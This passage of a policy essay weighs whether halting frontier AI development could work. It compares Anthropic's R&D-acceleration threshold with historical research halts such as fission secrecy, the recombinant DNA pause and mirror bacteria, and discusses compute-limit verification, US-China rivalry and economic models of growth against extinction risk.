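Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's own progress. In August, the company reported publicly that the speedup was "not yet" a factor of two. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic acknowledged there that the true figure might plausibly be above two, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

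The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so a trigger that depends on it is close to random. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Its policy allows it to count expected as well as observed acceleration, and the company said it was relying on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

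Dertouzos wanted people to wait until they had more than imagination to go on, but Anthropic applied a safety threshold on the basis of a forecast. The forecast has some evidence behind it, because AI has already sped up the company's work. The time it takes to get confirmation is also a good reason not to wait for it. The August report covered models as they stood on July 15, and METR published its review nearly four months later, on November 5. If Anthropic's models were improving at twice the old pace, the company made more than seven months' worth of progress at the old pace before outsiders gave their verdict, and a company that waits for confirmation will always act late by at least that much.

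But research may continue even after the threshold is met. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, has criticised Anthropic for dropping its earlier commitments to slow or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility helps when tests go out of date as quickly as these do, since a rigid rule might halt harmless work or miss an unforeseen danger. But it also means that outsiders can't tell what Anthropic would do after a warning, so they can't assign a value to q.

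## Whether a halt could work, and what it would cost

A halt that removes only a small part of the danger can do more harm than carrying on. So even people who share Joy's fears have to ask whether a halt would hold. Scientists and governments have restrained research before, and the table describes five attempts. Three of them began before anyone had shown that the work did harm: fission secrecy, the recombinant DNA pause and the call not to make mirror bacteria.

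| Case | What stopped | Who agreed | Who checked | How long it held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission secrecy, 1939–40 | Publication, but not research | American and British physicists, but not the French | From 1940, a committee of physicists | The first attempt failed within weeks. The second lasted until the bomb was public in 1945. |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | Molecular biologists worldwide | Nobody formally | Seven months, until safety rules replaced it |
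| Biological weapons, from 1969 | Making and storing the weapons | The United States, then the members of the 1972 convention | Nobody | It is still in force, but the Soviet Union broke it for about twenty years. |
| American virus pause, 2014–17 | New federal money for some risky experiments | The U.S. government | Officials who awarded grants | Three years, until case-by-case review replaced it |
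| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | Work aimed at creating them | 38 scientists, then some funders and the U.S. government | Funders only | Two years so far |

### Keeping fission quiet

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933 and feared the consequences from the start. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard expected many people to call this premature "until it will be too late to take any action".

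After the discovery of fission, Szilard and his friends asked physicists to delay publishing. Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", but he agreed to go along with the majority. Leading British physicists and Niels Bohr also agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused. The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes his refusal to a letter that one American group had already sent to a journal. Weart writes that Joliot's team also refused because they doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, feared losing money for nuclear power if others published first, and had read a news report that wrongly suggested Americans had already announced the French discovery.

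In April 1939 French physicists published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Many physicists concluded from it that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

The second attempt at secrecy went better. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but he kept the result secret after a senior colleague intervened. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's absorption, gave up on it and spent the war trying to get enough deuterium. By the summer of 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit had persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. He promised authors that they would eventually get credit.

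Keeping fission research secret probably slowed the German project to build an atomic bomb, but the Americans still built one. The secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that well-known scientists had stopped publishing in American journals and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Nobody had fallen ill, but the new methods made such experiments easy. Berg wrote in *Asilomar 1975: DNA modification secured* (2008) that everyone observed the pause.

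About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments required stronger containment, and researchers could use weakened bacteria that would not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules along these lines in 1976. ORF Middle East, a think tank, says the meeting also influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide. The NIH relaxed many of its rules within a few years, as the work turned out to be safer than people had feared.

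This is the most encouraging of the five cases, but also one of the easiest. The scientists gave up a few experiments for a few months and could see how to resume them, and hardly anyone was making money from the field. Competition soon made restraint harder. In 1977 a San Francisco laboratory that was racing to clone the gene for rat insulin used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it.

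### Joy's model treaty

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Joy calls this a "shining example" of relinquishment. But the United States gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies and good reason not to show poorer countries how to make a weapon they could afford. Nixon also already had evidence of harm, since Japan had used germs against Chinese civilians in the Second World War.

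The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its own programme. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. The convention provided for no inspectors. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

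In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, an American biologist whose advice had helped bring about Nixon's decision, considered their story plausible for years. When he and his colleagues were able to investigate, they found that most of the victims had lived or worked directly downwind of the plant. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

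Bill Joy wrote in 2000 that relinquishment would need "a verification regime similar to that for biological weapons". Governments were still trying to negotiate a regime for biological weapons at the time, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

The convention has still done some good. The American programme ended, most governments appear to comply, and none openly defends having such weapons. But Joy feared that a single laboratory could cause a catastrophe, and by that standard a treaty that failed to prevent the largest biological weapons programme in history is a poor model for a halt.

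### Pausing work on dangerous viruses

In October 2014 the U.S. government stopped new funding for a kind of *gain-of-function* research, experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. Staff at government laboratories had recently mishandled anthrax and a dangerous flu virus, and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. None of these accidents involved an enhanced virus, so the evidence of harm from such experiments was indirect.

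The pause initially halted 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them. In 2016 it also decided that the pause didn't cover a grant for work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, a decision people still argue about. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing such experiments one by one.

A recent American halt to some pathogen research shows the harm a halt can do when it covers too much. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend pathogen research that might be dangerous. Officials suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, but it kills more than a million people a year. If the suspended research would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to over 100,000 deaths.

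*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) then prohibited federal funding for seven broad kinds of gain-of-function research. Privately funded research can continue unless Congress acts. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter rules, said in comments for the Chinese report that the new ones could be both too loose and too strict. A microbiologists' society objected in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the rules would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

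### The call not to make mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things use right-handed DNA and build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems, and the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria, might fail to recognise it. It could feed on simple nutrients that have no handedness and multiply in people, crops and wildlife.

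In Adamala, Agashe and Belkaid's *Confronting risks of mirror life* (December 2024), 38 scientists called for a halt to efforts to create mirror life. A 299-page technical report supported their call, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they know of nobody still trying. Think Global Health quotes a later appeal that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks.

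ECOticias reports that a UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium and that two American foundations refused to fund such work. The U.S. policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes an international code of conduct as a step towards regulation.

This is an almost pure case of Joy's idea, since people are giving up a self-replicating organism before anyone can make it. But the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* says that most experts expect making it to take at least another decade. Two years of restraint are therefore weak evidence that people would hold back if they could make it next month.

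The campaign also resembles Kurzweil's proposal to ban particular designs. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists involved, says in Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that mirror molecules are useful and fairly safe, while mirror bacteria are dangerous and of little use. Scientists disagree about the research in between, especially on the mirror ribosome, which makes mirror proteins. It could help drug makers, but a mirror cell would need one too. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists consider it a red line. Oehm doesn't want the line to be "just before the final bad outcome", because even a small violation would then be dangerous. But drawing the line earlier means giving up more useful knowledge.

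David Perrin, a biochemist, doubts the danger altogether. He told Science Focus that mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in animals and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. Researchers can test both claims without making a mirror bacterium, and some have received grants to do so. Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. That would help enforce a ban, but detecting the organism after someone has made it may be too late.

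### How AI compares

AI is worth far more money than any other field of research was when people restrained it. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* cites a projection that spending on AI equipment and buildings could reach 2.5 per cent of American output in 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI have each been preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, far more than any gene-splicing company was worth in 1974.

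Algorithms and weights are easy to copy, but the chips for the largest training runs are scarce, and most of them are in two countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. Two governments could therefore restrain most of the largest training runs, which no two governments could do for biology.

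The number of developers is also manageable. By June 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified about thirty models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from about a dozen developers.

### Checking a limit on training compute

Suppose governments banned training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A leading chip of the early 2020s could do about 10^15 operations a second, though perhaps only 40 per cent of that in practice. A run at the limit would keep about 29,000 such chips busy for 100 days and use roughly 40 megawatts, as much electricity as some 30,000 American homes. Computing on that scale is hard to hide from satellites and power companies. Inspectors would still need to tell a banned training run from permitted uses of the same chips.

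Yonadav Shavit worked out a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In outline:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory to the data centre, so that inspectors know where they are.
2. Each chip occasionally stores a short code calculated from the weights it is working on, which serves as a fingerprint.
3. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model.
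4. Inspectors choose chips at random, match their fingerprints to the records, and repeat short stretches of training to make sure that the records are genuine.

Inspectors could detect a secret training run by checking a random sample of chips. If the run used 1 per cent of a country's chips, a sample of 300 would miss it only about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. But this works only for chips that inspectors know about, and engineers would have to add secure logging to the chips. Inspections would also need to cover reinforcement learning, which companies could otherwise use to improve a model after its pretraining reached the limit.

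Better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit on computing. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, close to Ho's estimate for language models, the run that needed 29,000 chips would need about 1,100 after three years and 40 after six. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting smaller and smaller buildings. The limit might weaken more slowly in practice, since Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that restricting large runs would also slow the search for better algorithms.

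A halt on the largest runs would not have to stop other computer science research. A university laboratory that ran eight of these chips all year would perform about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the limit. Most research on networks, databases, security and reliable software, including Joy's own, would continue unaffected, and Dertouzos could have kept his laboratory open.

The two are harder to keep apart if the halt has to last. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. It would also restrict research into more efficient training, because such research would defeat the limit. This is consistent, but it means policing research as well as data centres, which brings the proposal much closer to what Joy had in mind.

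### Whether a ban drives work underground

Kurzweil predicted that people would carry on forbidden research in secret. The Soviet bioweapons programme is good evidence for this, though it was a government programme that employed tens of thousands of people and had begun before the ban. No underground network of gene splicers appeared during the 1974 moratorium, and nobody seems to be making mirror bacteria in secret. Bans appear to drive work underground when a powerful organisation badly wants the result and nobody inspects the organisation.

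Whether a halt on AI could work also depends on what research remains legal. A secret group with 300 chips would need about 26 years to complete a training run that takes 29,000 chips 100 days. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the group would need only about one year. If open research continued and the results were public, the group could use these improvements. Without them, it would remain decades behind unless it stole a trained model.

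Martin describes a fatalistic belief in the AI industry that someone will eventually invent whatever is possible. Even if that is true, a delay can be useful. German physicists could have discovered that carbon was suitable for a reactor, but they did not do so during the war.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

Martin compares the AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, because none wants to slow down while the others take advantage. Governments are in much the same position, but whether theirs is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what a country gains by racing alone.

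Suppose each of two countries gets 8 if both slow down, 2 if both race, and 0 if it slows down while its rival races. If racing alone is worth 10, racing is better whatever the rival does, and an agreement will fail without penalties for cheating. But if the winner might lose control of its own AI, racing alone may be worth only 6. A country then does better by slowing down if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Inspections alone could then make an agreement stable, by giving each side confidence that the other will slow down.

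In September President Trump talked as though racing alone was worth 10. TechRadar reported that he said "whoever wins AI, wins" and refused to slow down because China would catch up. Chinese officials did not welcome the American proposals for pacing either. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering", and Beijing associated the calls with a Cold War playbook. Its suspicion is understandable, because Amodei had written in the same essay that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. A limit that froze every country's position would leave China second, and one that let China catch up would produce the result Trump wants to avoid.

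The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios) reported that the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after a summit in September. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The U.S. Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included this.

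Neither side has promised to slow anything down, so inspectors have nothing to verify yet. The incident channel is still useful because a country is more likely to believe in a shared danger if it hears about the other's accidents.

Other countries can't make up for a lack of agreement between the United States and China, because they have only about a tenth of the computing power in the UN panel's estimate. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that 22 countries declared in September that AI must stay under human control, and that Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Tanner and colleagues describe the two powers building separate alliances. Twenty-nine countries have signed up to a Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, while the United States has its own group to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

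In July, Nobel laureates and other experts meeting at the Vatican made a more modest request, to prevent AI from improving itself automatically unless people had the means to monitor and halt it (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). Rivals could build those means together before agreeing on when to use them.

### Who would pay for a halt

A halt would most directly harm people who need new medicines. Scientists could still use existing models if only the largest training runs were halted, so the loss would be smaller than under a complete ban on AI. But it would grow each year if larger models would have made better discoveries. Investors would also lose money. AI shares fell in September after company leaders called for a slowdown, and Martin thinks a costly decision by these companies would probably affect the whole American economy.

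A halt also requires surveillance, and how much depends on how many people could do the banned research. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagined a technology that would let almost anyone destroy a city. To prevent such attacks, he described a world where everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones that let the authorities monitor what they do. Guarding against the individuals armed with knowledge whom Joy feared would also mean watching individuals. Inspecting data centres is far less intrusive, but inspectors would have to watch many more people as algorithms improve and fewer chips are needed.

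Whoever is exempt from a halt gains power. The Biological Weapons Convention allows defensive research, and the Soviet Union disguised its weapons work as research on vaccines and medicine. The American policy of July 2026 includes an expedited review for some research "critical to national security". If a halt on AI applied to companies but not to armies, armies would end up with the strongest models, and they are especially hard to inspect. A halt that bound everyone would still favour the companies already in the lead, because newcomers could not legally train a model to match theirs.

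### Weighing growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones compared the benefits and risks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, using AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. People can stop at any time, keeping their gains and ending the risk. They should continue as long as

g > δv

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts with v at about 6, based on estimates of what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death. With growth at 10 per cent and the risk at 1 per cent, growth is more than 6 times the risk, so people should use AI at first. As they get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. They should stop using AI when v reaches 10.

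How long that takes depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption:

| Value of doubling consumption a second time | Years of AI before stopping | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same as the first time | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Half as much | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| A quarter as much | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

Changing an assumption about the value of money therefore lowers the chance of extinction that people should accept from one in three to about one in forty. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, people should never start, because 2 times 6 is more than 10.

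Jones also considered an AI that makes people live longer, and found that they should then accept much larger risks. Someone who cared only about expected years of life would accept a 50 per cent chance of immediate death if surviving meant living more than twice as long. But the simplest model leaves out the main reason for a temporary pause, which is to make AI safer in the meantime.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without a great medical advance. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to build it now or never, they should build it as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about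 97 per cent.

The figure is so high because the promised reward is enormous. If superintelligence only doubled people's remaining years, from 40 to 80, the limit would be 50 per cent. The calculation also assumes that everyone would share the benefit. Some people would refuse such a gamble even if it gave them more years on average.

Bostrom thinks some delay can be justified, because waiting can reduce the risk. A simplified version of his reasoning gives a rough test. About one person in 130, or 0.76 per cent, dies each year. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, those who die while waiting lose an 80 per cent chance of a very long life, so a year's delay does about as much harm as raising the risk by 0.6 percentage points. Waiting is worthwhile if a year of safety research would lower the risk by more than that. If Amodei is right that a year or two could greatly reduce the danger,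 the delay would easily be worthwhile by this test.

Under many of the assumptions he tried, Bostrom found it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, when researchers could study the real system. He also warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His plan depends on developers being able to stop at the last moment, and Oehm thinks it is too dangerous to set the limit that late.

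Bostrom's 2026 calculation counts only people already alive. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.
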